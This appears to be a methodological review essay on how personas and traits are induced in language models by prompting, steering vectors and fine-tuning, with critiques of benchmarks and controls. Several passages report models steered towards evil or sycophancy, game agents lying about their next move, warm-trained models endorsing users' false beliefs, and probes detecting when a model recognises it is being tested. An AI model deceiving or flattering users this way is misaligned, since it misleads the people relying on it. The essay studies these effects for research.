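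On the website, the model orders from a mock restaurant, and a program checks every item in the cart and the submitted order. In the desktop version, the model uses a food-ordering application called QuickBite by looking at the screen and clicking. Fixed rules like the cart check make up 78.5 percent of the benchmark's checks, and a language model does the rest. Most scores therefore depend on what the model did, which avoids the main weakness of personality questionnaires.

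### Where the word "vegan" appears

According to the paper, the word "vegan" never appears in any prompt. This seems to conflict with the rest of the design, because the benchmark's audit requires the profile to contain the target trait, and the system prompt contains the full profile. A model given no information about the diet could pass only by luck or because it tended to choose plant-based food anyway.

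The paper most likely means that the word is missing from the task but the profile still conveys the diet. The audit bans trait names from the instructions and searches the task materials for them, but the paper doesn't mention banning them from the profile.

The profiles probably come from a related project that Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe in *MatrAIx*. Its public collection has about a million profiles with a shared set of 1,290 attributes, including diet type. Each attribute filled in for a profile has a plain-language description, so the model may see the word "vegan", a sentence such as "She eats no animal products", or both. The paper prints no complete profile that would settle this. The source is also uncertain because *AgentPersonaBench* calls its profiles entirely synthetic, while Li and colleagues based about 60 percent of their public collection on real biographies,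 product reviews and survey answers.

With either wording, the vegan task tests whether a model applies a stated fact without a reminder. This is harder than following the instruction "order vegan food", because the model has to pick out the one relevant line among hundreds. But the model could still treat that line as a standing instruction about food.

The high scores also seem to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that one line in a full profile had at most a tenth of its usual effect. But their models had not been trained to follow instructions, and that training may teach a model to pick out the relevant line.

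### Scanning for leaks and guesses

The leak scan searches everything the model can read during the task for the trait's name and for labels that reveal the right answer. A menu may list a dish's ingredients, since a real vegan would read them, but it can't mark the dish as the correct choice. Human reviewers look for subtler clues, such as a note in a file that someone "never mentions alcohol". Fourteen reviewers examined 3,882 candidate tasks and sent 1,957 back for revision at least once.

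The scan removes words about the trait from the task. It complements the method Bai and colleagues used for the surgical chairs, which removed words about the decision from the persona. Neither method prevents the persona from implying the action.

In another of the benchmark's tasks, a software developer's profile says that the developer writes no comments, indents by two spaces and does little error handling. The model has to write a function that reads a temperature log, with no instructions about style in the task. A program then counts the comments, indentation spaces and error-handling blocks. This task can pass the leak scan even though the profile states exactly the behaviour that the program measures. A model that writes the code as described has followed the profile, but it hasn't generalised from a disposition to new behaviour.

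The researchers also check that a model can't pass by guessing, using a program to test strategies that ignore the content, such as always picking the first option. In the vegan survey, half the dishes in each question are plant-based, so random choices pass with probability (1/2)³, or 12.5 percent.

That figure is a calculation, and the paper reports no scores for models without a persona. A real model's choices depend on the menu and on its own preferences. If it picked a plant-based dish 80 percent of the time without any profile, perhaps because it rates such food as healthier, it would pass the survey in 0.8³, or 51 percent, of runs. If it picked plant-based dishes only 30 percent of the time, it would pass in about 3 percent. A high score with the vegan profile would be much more impressive in the second case. The paper lists runs with no persona and with shuffled personas as future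 work, to serve as baselines for predicting what real people do.

Li and colleagues ran a closer version of the missing control. They tested ten attributes in surveys, chats, websites and applications, each time with five personas at one end of the attribute and five at the other. A language model judged that the persona's behaviour fitted its profile in 366 of 400 trials, or 91.5 percent. A model that ignored its profile and always behaved the same way would score 50 percent, because it would succeed at one end and fail at the other. The profiles therefore clearly affected behaviour, although a direct instruction could have done the same. The effect was least reliable in applications, where personas succeeded in at least four of five trials at both ends for only six of the ten attributes, compared with nine in each of the other environments.

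### What the scores show

Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest overall score in *AgentPersonaBench*, passing 84.7 percent of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 82.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra passed 82.1 percent. The weakest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, passed 50.5 percent. The differences between kinds of trait were larger. The table shows pass rates for the 19 models scored by the same judge.

| Kind of trait | Lowest | Median | Highest |
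|---|---|---|---|
| Diet and other health habits | 60.9% | 91.3% | 100% |
| Attitude to risk | 67.6% | 84.3% | 92.2% |
| Big Five | 60.0% | 72.2% | 85.4% |
| Interest in sports | 26.1% | 49.7% | 80.4% |

The Big Five and risk results are the most relevant to personality research, but they rest on small numbers of trials, as low as 58 and 34 for some models. If the profiles come from the collection by Li and colleagues, the Big Five category consists of narrower attributes, such as imagination and emotionality, so a high score there wouldn't show that a model can play an agreeable person in general. The overall scores depend mainly on interests, because 1,404 of the 2,460 tasks concern them.

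Nearly half of the tasks check several traits at once, usually three, and weaker models do much worse on these. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 72.1 percent of single-trait tasks but only 40.8 percent of multi-trait tasks. Three independent checks, each with a 72.1 percent pass rate, would all succeed only 37 percent of the time, so the drop doesn't show that having to express several traits at once weakens each one. The paper notes that showing this would require single-trait and multi-trait versions of the same scenario.

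Requiring a model to pass on all four interfaces also lowers the score. The researchers compared six OpenAI models on 140 single-trait scenarios that have a version for each interface. GPT-6 Astra passed all four versions in 64.3 percent of the scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Luna in 37.9 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the top score of 84.7 percent, which comes from a Google model on the full set of tasks.

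Much of the fall is also a matter of arithmetic. Astra passed 85.0 percent of the scenarios as surveys, 85.7 percent as chats, 89.3 percent on websites and 80.0 percent in applications. If its failures were independent, it would pass all four versions

0.850 × 0.857 × 0.893 × 0.800 = 52 percent

of the time. The real figure is higher because its failures tended to fall on the same scenarios.

Some of the inconsistency between interfaces may be ordinary variation between runs. Astra's result differed between the survey and the chat in 27 of the 140 scenarios, or 19.3 percent. When the researchers repeated identical tasks with two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two runs disagreed on 8.0 to 25.7 percent of tasks, depending on the model and interface. Without repeated runs of Astra, we cannot tell how many of its 27 changes were due to the interface.

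The gap between surveys and applications is better established. All six models did better on surveys, GPT-5.6 Luna by 21.4 percentage points. Only Astra's gap, 5.0 points, was small enough to be due to chance. But desktop tasks also require accurate clicking, so a model with a vegan persona could order the wrong dish because it clicked the wrong button.

### When giving way is in character

In the chats, someone presses the model to act against its profile. The median pass rate for food-related traits was 81.2 percent on surveys and 49.3 percent in chats. For values and motivations, it was slightly higher in chats, at 87.8 percent compared with 86.2 percent on surveys. The researchers see the drop for everyday preferences as a failure to maintain the persona.

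Requiring the same choice every time is fair for the vegan, who shouldn't accept salmon however politely the assistant offers it. It is less fair for a mere preference, since someone who loves Italian food may happily try a Thai restaurant on a friend's recommendation. A benchmark with this requirement gives full marks to a caricature who refuses every such suggestion and lower marks to a more lifelike character.

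One of the website tasks is similarly debatable. In it, a persona sceptical of social media chooses applications for a new device. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 installed photo-sharing and public-feed applications and failed, while GPT-6 Sol chose encrypted notes and a weather tool and passed. Sol's choice clearly fits the description better, but many people who distrust social media use it anyway, so without human data we don't know how often a realistic sceptic should pass.

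### Statements the model already agrees with

In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) used sample statements as a cue to try to stop models from becoming more antisocial as they played against one another. "Implicit traits" are tendencies that a model already shows when its prompt doesn't ask for them. The researchers made these tendencies explicit in the prompt.

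Each model first answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, including agreeableness, psychopathy and the belief that the end justifies the means. A trait counted as core if the model gave the matching answer at least 85 percent of the time. During the game, the researchers inserted statements typical of the model's core traits. An agreeable model, for example, might be reminded that it believes in treating others kindly and respectfully.

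Each game was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or stag hunt. In chicken, both players lose badly if neither gives way. In stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can settle for a hare alone. The games had three players and five rounds, with a short conversation before every decision. In the most relevant condition, one player had a benevolent prompt and another had a malicious one. The researchers tracked the traits of the third player, whose default prompt simply called it "a competitive game player".

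The main results are changes in questionnaire scores from before to after the game. The table shows these changes, in percentage points, for the default player.

| Model and trait | No reminder | Default prompt repeated | Default prompt and statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, agreeableness | −32 | −46 | −6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, psychopathy | +35 | +46 | +1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, agreeableness | −15 | −29 | 0 |
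| DeepSeek V3.2, end justifies the means | +28 | +36 | +1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, agreeableness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The statements kept Llama and DeepSeek much closer to their original answers, while gpt-oss-120B barely changed in any condition. Repeating the default prompt made Llama and DeepSeek more antisocial, which is not very surprising, since the repeated text describes the model as competitive.

The result is weak evidence that the statements restored a disposition. Chang and colleagues took the statements from the same collection as the questionnaire, and the model answered the final questions with the earlier conversation still in its input. A model that has just read that kindness is important will probably agree with another statement about kindness. The fall in psychopathy scores is slightly more informative, but many questions about psychopathy are nearly the reverse of questions about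 kindness. Inserting statements about an unrelated subject, such as gardening, equally often would show how much of the change came from interrupting the game.

The players' choices in the games would be better evidence. None of the statements needs to mention a stag or a hare, so a model that hunted more stags after reading about kindness would have had to connect kindness with hunting stags. The main results include win rates, which were higher with the added statements than with the repeated default prompt in three of the four models. But a player can win by cooperating with the right opponent or by betraying everyone, so we can't tell from a win rate whether the model behaved more kindly.

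### Past choices and emotional stories

A record of past choices can indicate a persona's character without adjectives or professed beliefs. Li and colleagues built about 98,000 of their public profiles from the review histories of Amazon customers, but they had a language model turn each history into stated attributes, which made the cue direct. If the prompt contained the reviews themselves, the model being tested would have to infer the character from them.

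For a money-sharing task, the character's past choices should come from other areas of life and shouldn't mention money or sharing. They also shouldn't all have the same form. If the character picks option B in ten examples, the model may pick B again just to continue the pattern. If the kinder option always requires the bigger sacrifice, the model may continue that pattern too. A researcher can vary the position of the kind option and the sacrifice it requires, and include a comparison character whose past choices show no consistent trait.

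*Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias* (Coda-Forno et al., 2023) reports that, after reading anxiety-inducing text, GPT-3.5 explored more in a decision task and gave more biased answers to questions about social groups. A later version, covering 12 models, still reports the effect on bias, but its title no longer mentions exploration. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion et al., 2025) reports that traumatic stories more than doubled GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire and that relaxation exercises partly reversed the rise. Those scores are self-reports, so they don't show that the model's choices changed.

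An anxious story contains no instructions for answering a question about social groups, so instruction-following is unlikely to explain a change in the answer. The story could still affect the answer without creating anything like anxiety, because a text about danger makes words about threat more likely, and stereotypes about some groups contain those words. A sad story of the same length, with no danger in it, would help distinguish this effect of wording from something like anxiety.

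Even a result free of confounds would concern a passing state, not a lasting trait such as neuroticism, because a calm person can also be frightened by a car crash. To induce the trait with stories, a researcher would probably need several in which the same character worries about minor things, followed by a task unrelated to the stories.

### Why the benchmark and the questionnaire studies seem to disagree

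*The Personality Illusion* found that an agreeable persona greatly changed how a model described itself but had little effect on how often it gave in to a user. In *AgentPersonaBench*, the best models acted consistently with their profiles more than 80 percent of the time. These results are compatible because the studies differ in several ways, each of which could explain much of the gap.

The most obvious difference is that the models in *The Personality Illusion* are older and often much smaller than those in the benchmark, which include some of the strongest models of autumn 2026. Newer models may be better at detecting when a trait matters. But no model appears in both studies, so we can't tell how much of the gap the difference in models explains.

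The traits also differ in how strongly they predict behaviour. Being vegan nearly determines whether someone orders beef, whereas being agreeable only makes someone a little more likely to give up a moral opinion, since an agreeable person can politely keep their view. Li and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their own applications. Personas with different levels of trust behaved differently in a task involving the financial software OpenBB, and all three models ranked the trust groups in the same order. In a meal-planning task, however, none of 82 attributes had a statistically reliable association with the persona's stated likelihood of following the plan.

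The benchmark's categories only partly fit this explanation. Models did better on diet than on the Big Five, as it predicts, but they did worst on interest in sports, which should often point to a particular choice. The categories also differ in difficulty, mix of interfaces and number of traits checked per task, so the ranking isn't a clean test of the explanation. The Big Five tasks were also designed around situations in which the trait should lead to a different choice, which makes a match between trait and action more likely than in a general test of sycophancy or risk-taking.

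The two studies also measure different things. Adherence is the share of choices that fit the persona, while *The Personality Illusion* tested whether behaviour differed between runs with the persona and with a default prompt. Suppose a model orders plant-based food in 80 percent of runs without a persona and in 85 percent with a vegan persona. Its adherence is 85 percent, but the persona's effect is 5 percentage points. Now suppose an agreeable persona raises the rate of giving way from 10 to 30 percent. The effect is 20 points, four times as large, but adherence would be 30 percent if giving way were scored as the fitting choice for every agreeable character.

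The correlations between questionnaires and behaviour in *The Personality Illusion* aren't comparable with adherence either. A model that played the vegan perfectly in every run would have 100 percent adherence, but its orders would never vary, so they couldn't correlate with anything.

Researchers could compare the studies properly by running the benchmark's tasks three times, once with the original trait, once with its contrasting value and once without the attribute. They could then measure the trait's effect on adherence and compare it with the effects in *The Personality Illusion*. They would have to check the rest of the profile, because an interest in animal rights or barbecue could reveal the diet even after the line stating it is removed. They could also give the newer models the moral dilemmas from *The Personality Illusion*. If an agreeable profile still made no difference, the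 age of the models would no longer be a good explanation for that study's result.

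## Traits induced by training or by steering

Every persona described so far, however indirect, was text that the model could read while making its choice, so the model could treat it as an instruction. Researchers can instead induce the trait by training the model further, which changes its weights, or by steering it, which adds a vector to its internal activations as it runs. At test time the model then sees only the task, so it can't be following a persona description in its prompt. The subjects in ordinary persona experiments all resemble Orne's pretenders, and a trained or steered model is closer to the comparison group that those experiments lack.

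Wording can still leak in through the training data or the prompts used to compute a steering vector. If the training examples show an assistant sharing money, a model that shares money afterwards may be reproducing those examples. Researchers usually compute steering vectors from the model's activations on persona prompts. If those prompts say "highly cooperative", the vector may push the model towards a game option called "Cooperate" because of the shared wording. We therefore need to know what the training text or the persona prompts contained.

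### How researchers compute a steering vector

A language model passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Adding the same list of numbers to every activation at one layer shifts the output in a consistent way.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did this for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. They adapted a method by Chen and colleagues to base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. For the evil trait, the procedure was as follows:

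1. Write five pairs of descriptions of a character called Alex. In one pair, the evil Alex has a "chillingly clear intent: to cause harm", while the good Alex has a strong ethical compass.
2. Combine each description with 20 openings, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", and let the model continue the text.
3. Have another language model score the continuations, and discard any that are incoherent or don't fit the intended character.
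4. Record the activations at one layer, average them over the generated tokens, and subtract the average for the good Alex from the average for the evil one.

If *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ are the two averages, the vector is *v* = *h*⁺ − *h*⁻. To steer the model, the researchers change each activation *h* at that layer during the response to

*h* + *cμv*/‖*v*‖,

where *μ* is the typical length of an activation at that layer and *c* sets the strength. At *c* = 0.5, a common setting in the study, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation.

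The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of continuations share, such as Alex's name and the wallet, but not the other differences between the descriptions. In the description of the sycophantic Alex, every opinion he forms evaporates "the moment he senses disagreement". That is almost exactly the behaviour the judge later checks for, so the vector may encode the behaviour rather than a disposition behind it.

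Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept the questions separate. They tested each vector on 20 new openings without any description of Alex's character, such as one in which he advises somebody on getting ahead quickly at work. A vector that encoded only something about wallets would fail this test. But the task was still the same, because the model was completing sentences about Alex and the judge was scoring the same trait. A held-out task would be something like dividing money with a stranger.

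### Steering in the prisoner's dilemma

*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* used a task much further from its extraction prompts. The researchers steered Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) towards or away from each Big Five trait while it played ten-round games. The paired extraction prompts told the model that its personality was "100%" or "0%" of the trait. The researchers took the main direction in which the paired activations differed and added 3.5 times that direction to a block of middle layers at every token.

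The agreeableness vector had large effects, which the table gives as medians.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Steered towards agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with an opponent that always defects | 0% | 44% |
| Cooperates when an opponent returns to cooperating | 0% | 75% |
| Defects in response to a defection | 100% | 25% |
| Lies about its next move to an altruistic opponent | 70% | 0% |
| Lies about its next move to a selfish opponent | 70% | 10% |

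When two models steered towards agreeableness played each other, they served 60 percent fewer years in prison than an unsteered pair. Steering towards conscientiousness also cut lying, to 10 percent with the altruistic opponent and 20 percent with the selfish one.

The game prompt contained no personality, and the extraction prompts never mentioned the game, so the result is stronger evidence of a trait effect than one from a prompt that calls the player "highly cooperative". Leaked wording is still possible, because the options were "cooperate" and "defect", and "cooperative" is a common synonym for "agreeable". A vector that makes words like "kind" and "together" more likely could also make "cooperate" more likely, whatever the payoffs. In one sample, the agreeable model chose to continue "this beautiful pattern of cooperation", which fits either explanation. Replacing the action names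 with neutral labels, as Huynh and colleagues did in their prompted games, would help distinguish a trait effect from leaked wording.

The experiment also didn't include random vectors as a control. Vectors for the other traits served as a partial control, since a general disturbance should have affected the game whichever trait the researchers chose. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness all reduced unprovoked defection to a median of zero, so that effect isn't specific to agreeableness. The increase in forgiveness is more specific, because agreeableness increased it the most. The size of the changes is harder to interpret, since the researchers chose the factor of 3.5 to make steering as strong as possible.

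### Random vectors, reworded prompts and other tasks

Adding any large vector to a model's activations may disrupt the model, and it might then forgive more often only because it is playing the game less competently. Researchers can check this by adding a random vector of equal length at the same layer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran this control and a stricter one, in which they randomly swapped the "evil" and "good" labels on the continuations before computing the difference. The stricter control uses the same text as the real vector and removes only the text's link to the trait.

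For all four traits, the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of either control. The real vector raised sycophancy by as much as 42.5 points on the judge's 100-point scale, while the controls usually lowered it. General disturbance is therefore a poor explanation for these results.

A random vector is a weak control, however, because it is almost unrelated to any trait. In a space with *d* dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically around 1/√*d*, or 0.016 with 4,000 dimensions. If the agreeableness vector has a larger effect than a random one, its direction matters, but that direction could represent politeness, optimism or a tendency to say yes. Vectors for those alternatives, scaled to the same length, would be a stronger control.

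Even this low bar can be informative, since the general personality vectors in Kocielnik and colleagues' card game failed to clear it.

The wording of the extraction prompts can strongly affect the resulting vector. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied vectors used to detect whether a model recognises a test. They are calculated by the same subtraction of averages, but are used to read the model's state rather than change it. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use, and used the same tasks in each combination. Vectors from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while vectors from different wordings averaged 0.37.

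Using more tasks with one wording therefore gives a very precise measurement of that wording. Only 27.3 percent of the variation in Noël's vectors was common to all the wordings. Suppose that a share *s* of each vector is common and that the rest is unrelated between wordings. The common share of an average over *K* wordings is then

*s*/[*s* + (1 − *s*)/*K*].

With *s* = 0.273, averaging over ten wordings would raise it from 27 to about 79 percent. This is only a rough guide, because the real wordings overlap in more complicated ways. Averaging keeps any clue that every wording contains, as it does with paraphrased personas.

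Different vectors can produce the same broad trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories, and found cosine similarities below 0.5 between them. Each vector made text in all three formats more evil, and eight of the nine increases were statistically significant. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one format. But the vectors produced different kinds of evil. The dialogue vector, for example, rarely led to sadism and more often led to harm justified by ideals.

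Even when results agree across formats, researchers still need to test on unrelated tasks, including some that the trait shouldn't affect. They should fix the steering layer and strength before running these tests, because searching for the best setting separately on each task would make success much easier.

### A contrary prompt after training

Researchers can train a preference into a model and then try to override it with a prompt. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two personality types from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, Thinking (deciding by logic and consistency) and Feeling (deciding by empathy and personal values).

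Researchers trained four open-weight models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters on 12,159 pairs of answers, each containing a Thinking answer and a Feeling answer to the same request. They used direct preference optimization, which makes one answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. To train the opposite preference, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. Both versions of a model therefore trained on exactly the same text, which is a strong control for topics and vocabulary.

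The researchers then gave the models tasks from other datasets. In one, the model saw the beginning of a conversation about films and accepted a recommendation, rejected it or asked for more information. Training towards Feeling made all four models ask for more information more often than training towards Thinking did. In Llama 3.2 3B, the rates were 74.8 percent after training towards Feeling and 5.9 percent after training towards Thinking. The difference was statistically significant in every model except Qwen2.5 7B.

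In the opposite-prompt test, the researchers told Feeling-trained models to use a Thinking preference. The table shows how often each model asked for more information.

| Model | Original model | Feeling training | Feeling prompt only | Thinking prompt only | Feeling training, Thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.0% | 74.8% | 5.9% | 10.1% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.1% | 84.0% | 78.2% | 64.7% | 91.6% |
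| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 91.6% | 90.8% | 73.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.7% | 68.1% | 52.9% | 11.8% | 14.3% |

The most useful comparison is between the last two columns, which share a prompt and differ only in training, so obedience to the current prompt can't explain the gap between them. Even with a prompt to use Thinking, Llama 3.2 3B asked for information 46.2 percentage points more often after Feeling training. Without a prompt, the difference was 53.8 points, so the prompt reduced the training effect by only about a seventh.

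The other models give weaker evidence. In Qwen2.5 7B, training had barely changed the behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Thinking prompt itself increased requests for information, from 36.1 to 64.7 percent, so it did not work against the training. The test works only if the contrary prompt shifts the original model's behaviour in the opposite direction to training.

The first row also shows that a trained trait can differ from a prompted trait with the same name. Training Llama 3.2 3B for the Feeling trait more than tripled its requests for information, while a Feeling prompt cut them to 5.9 percent. At least one of the two methods must have changed something other than a single Feeling disposition.

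The travel results have the same problem. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 39.0 percent of travel proposals after Thinking training and 18.8 percent after Feeling training, compared with 29.4 percent originally. With a Feeling prompt, the Thinking-trained version accepted 56.7 percent. But the Feeling prompt also raised acceptance in the original model, to 34.4 percent, so this result doesn't show whether the trained preference would survive a prompt that pushed against it. In the other three models, the two kinds of training differed by less than 3 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

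### How much of the training effect survives

Liu and colleagues report that a trained tendency kept its direction under an opposing prompt in 102 of 138 comparisons, or 73.9 percent. They compare the trained model under the opposing prompt with the original model under no prompt, which mixes the effect of training with that of the prompt. They also count a shift of zero as keeping its direction. In roughly 26 of the 102 cases, the published figures show no change from the original model, with or without the opposing prompt. Excluding those cases from both counts lowers the share to about 68 percent. Chance alone would often preserve the direction of a shift, which makes this share weaker evidence that trained tendencies persist.

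Direction also says little about how much of an effect remains. Let *p*(*m*, *q*) be the rate at which model *m* makes a choice under prompt *q*. The training effect under that prompt is

*E*(*q*) = *p*(trained, *q*) − *p*(original, *q*).

The next table compares *E* under the contrary prompt with *E* under no prompt for the Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B. The comparison shows how much of the trait effect remains under the contrary prompt.

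| Choice | Training effect, no prompt | Training effect, Thinking prompt | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information about a film | +53.8 points | +46.2 points | 86% |
| Pick a machine with fewer past observations | −43.0 points | −12.3 points | 29% |
| Pick the gamble with more variable payoffs | +15.3 points | +1.5 points | 10% |

A single disposition could still affect some tasks more than others, but we would need to explain why its effect varies so much. Perhaps the prompt gives clearer guidance on some choices than on others. An instruction to use "objective logic" is fairly clear guidance for gambles, but a logical person could either ask another question about a film or accept the recommendation.

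On the questionnaire, the Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B chose Feeling answers on 82.6 percent of items without a prompt but only 10.9 percent with the Thinking prompt, close to the original model's 8.7 percent with the same prompt. The Thinking prompt thus removed nearly all of the training effect on the model's description of itself but left most of the effect on its film conversations. A researcher who had checked only the questionnaire would have concluded that the prompt had overridden the training.

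### Preferences and response habits

General damage to the models is unlikely to explain these results. Training changed accuracy by less than 1.2 percentage points in 22 of 24 comparisons on tests of knowledge and reasoning. A habit of avoiding commitment is a more plausible alternative explanation. In another test, the models had to decide whether an indirect reply meant yes or no, such as when someone asked about spicy food says that they always carry hot sauce. The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B called 72.4 percent of the replies unclear, compared with 23.9 percent for the original model and 2.7 percent for the Thinking version.

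A model that has learned to avoid commitment would call replies unclear, ask more questions about films and accept fewer trips, even without empathy or personal values. It could have learned the habit from the training pairs, since a sympathetic answer to someone's problem often ends with a question, while a logical one may go straight to a verdict. Counting the questions in the two sets of answers would test this. If the Feeling answers contained far more questions, the researchers could retrain the models on pairs with equal numbers.

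A preference for the letter B may have affected the gamble results. The Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B chose option B 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 58.4 percent for the original model and 38.3 percent for the Thinking version. Feeling training also increased the choice of B in the other three models. If the riskier gamble was more often option B, a preference for that letter could look like a taste for risk. The models may instead have chosen B because it was riskier. Presenting every gamble in both orders would distinguish the two explanations.

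### Personality from ordinary text

A model can also change after further training on text with no personality labels. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on 11 mixtures of text, each with about 69 million tokens. A "legal analyst" model was trained on court documents, a "business advisor" on company emails and technical forums, and a "literary classicist" on old books. Each model then took a 1,000-item Big Five questionnaire. The training text wasn't chosen to demonstrate the traits, so leakage from descriptions of the target traits is much less of a concern.

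The researchers propose that text with long sentences and a repetitive vocabulary makes a model more conscientious. Legal and philosophical texts fit this pattern and produced a conscientiousness score of 3.30 out of 5. Old books and Wikipedia had similarly long sentences but a more varied vocabulary, and produced a score of 2.93. The researchers also attribute the relatively high agreeableness of a mathematical model (3.14) to personal pronouns, such as the "we" in "we denote".

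A third claim is that commands in the training text increase extraversion, but the paper's results don't support it. The mathematical text had by far the most commands, at 12.1 percent of sentences, yet the model trained on it scored 2.99 for extraversion, compared with 3.33 for the original model. Across all 11 models, the correlation between commands and extraversion is about −.32, which is too weak to establish a negative relationship with so few models.

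The scores may not measure personality. A model answering at random on a 1-to-5 scale would average 3, with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Before the additional training, Llama 3 8B had averages between 3.07 and 3.33 and standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44. The 11 new models also had averages near 3. With roughly 200 items per trait, each average has a standard error of about 0.1, so the mathematical model's 0.07-point gain in agreeableness over the original could easily be chance. A few larger differences could be real, though they might reflect a changed preference for certain answer options.

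Even reliable scores wouldn't show which feature of the text was responsible, because legal documents and old books differ in subject, age, sentence length and much else. To isolate the effect of commands, a researcher could rewrite one set of documents to contain more or fewer commands while leaving the facts unchanged.

### From risky choices to self-description

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on decisions about money in which the answer was always the riskier option. The training examples contained no statement that the model liked risk, and the researchers avoided words that would have named the tendency. Afterwards, the models described themselves as bold or risk-seeking, while models trained on the cautious options described themselves as cautious.

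Lexical leakage is an unlikely explanation, because the training contained only choices and the test required answers in words. The model must have connected its choices with the general idea of risk. The experiment also reverses the usual order of persona experiments, which start with a description and look for a change in behaviour.

Something narrower than a broad disposition could still explain the result. A model that has learned only to pick risky investments would be right to call itself risk-seeking with money. To show that the trait is broader, researchers would need to test the model on choices that involve no financial gamble, such as whether to take an unmarked trail late in the afternoon. They would also need to check that the model hadn't just become more likely to choose the option with the largest number.

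### Warmth and factual errors

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested behaviour further from what they had trained. They rewrote assistants' replies in ordinary conversations to sound warmer while keeping the factual content, trained five models on the rewritten replies, and asked the models factual and medical questions. The warm models made more errors than the original ones, by 10 to 30 percentage points on the tasks in the paper's headline result. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

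Any additional training might make a model less accurate, so the researchers also trained models on cold versions of the replies. These models were about as accurate as the original models or more accurate. Something about warmth therefore seems to have caused the errors, and the training procedure, the number of examples and the subjects of the conversations are unlikely causes.

Of the training results, this is the strongest evidence of an effect beyond the trained behaviour, because the models were trained on tone and their factual answers changed. But the change could come from a learned opening rather than from any concern for the user's feelings. Warm replies often begin by validating the other person, and a model that has learned to open with "I completely understand why you feel that way" may be less likely to continue with "but you're wrong". Requiring a one-word answer would remove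 the opening, so any remaining errors would need another explanation.

### What the training data contained

The table compares the training text with the later test in each study.

| Study | What the model practised | What the researchers tested | Did the target behaviour appear in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Thinking or Feeling answers to the same requests | Conversations, gambles and other choices | The tasks came from elsewhere, but habits such as asking questions may have appeared |
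| Wang and colleagues | Legal, literary, technical and other texts | Answers to a personality questionnaire | Not by design |
| Betley and colleagues | Risky choices about money | Descriptions of the model itself | The choices did, the descriptions did not |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Warmly worded replies | Factual accuracy | Warm wording did, errors did not by design |

A "no" in the last column is useful, but it covers only the additional training. The original models had already been trained on many descriptions of risk-takers and sympathetic friends. Additional training on choices or tone could have brought out one of these characters, much as Marks and colleagues propose for the assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide some support for this idea. They extracted usable persona vectors after only 0.22 percent of OLMo 3's pretraining, and vectors from early stages still steered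 the finished assistant.

A model that takes on a familiar character may also take on the stereotypes attached to it. If a warm character avoids correcting people, that could reflect a stereotype of warm people, which training would make more durable than a prompt would.

The persistence of a behavior under contrary instructions can't settle the question either. People keep habits when told to stop, and a trained model may go on asking questions because training made questions more likely. A task in which the model can't ask questions could help distinguish an empathetic disposition from a habit of asking them. The disposition should still affect how much the model gives to somebody in need or how it words a refusal, while the habit should have no effect.

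## One experiment that combines the controls

A hypothetical experiment on agreeableness and sharing shows how to combine the controls. Its prompts and numbers are invented, except for findings from named studies.

A language model plays one round of a public goods game with three other players. Each player has 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four. For each token contributed, the contributor therefore loses half a token overall and each of the others gains half a token.

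### Four prompts and one subtraction

| Condition | Prompt | Mean contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral persona | "You are a tall and left-handed person. You wake early, you drink tea with milk, and you take the same route to work." | 10 |
| Trait with telling words | "You are a warm and cooperative person. You listen closely, you like to contribute, and you put the group's interests first." | 17 |
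| Trait without telling words | "You are a warm and patient person. You listen closely, you speak gently, and you enjoy hearing other people's good news." | 12 |
| Bare directive | "Put most of your tokens into the shared pot." | 18 |

The directive describes no character and serves as the positive control, showing how much the model contributes when it simply obeys.

The two trait personas differ in three phrases. "Like to contribute" names the action, "cooperative" comes close to naming it, and "put the group's interests first" implies it. The replacements are in plain English, unlike the jargon Wang and colleagues substituted for the action words in their mystery-game personas, so misunderstanding of the text is unlikely to explain a drop in contributions.

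Compared with the neutral persona, the agreeable persona adds 7 tokens with the leaked wording and 2 tokens, or 29 percent as many, without it. The 2 tokens can be attributed to agreeableness and the other 5 to the leaked wording only if the rewritten persona conveys the trait as well as the original and the two effects are additive.

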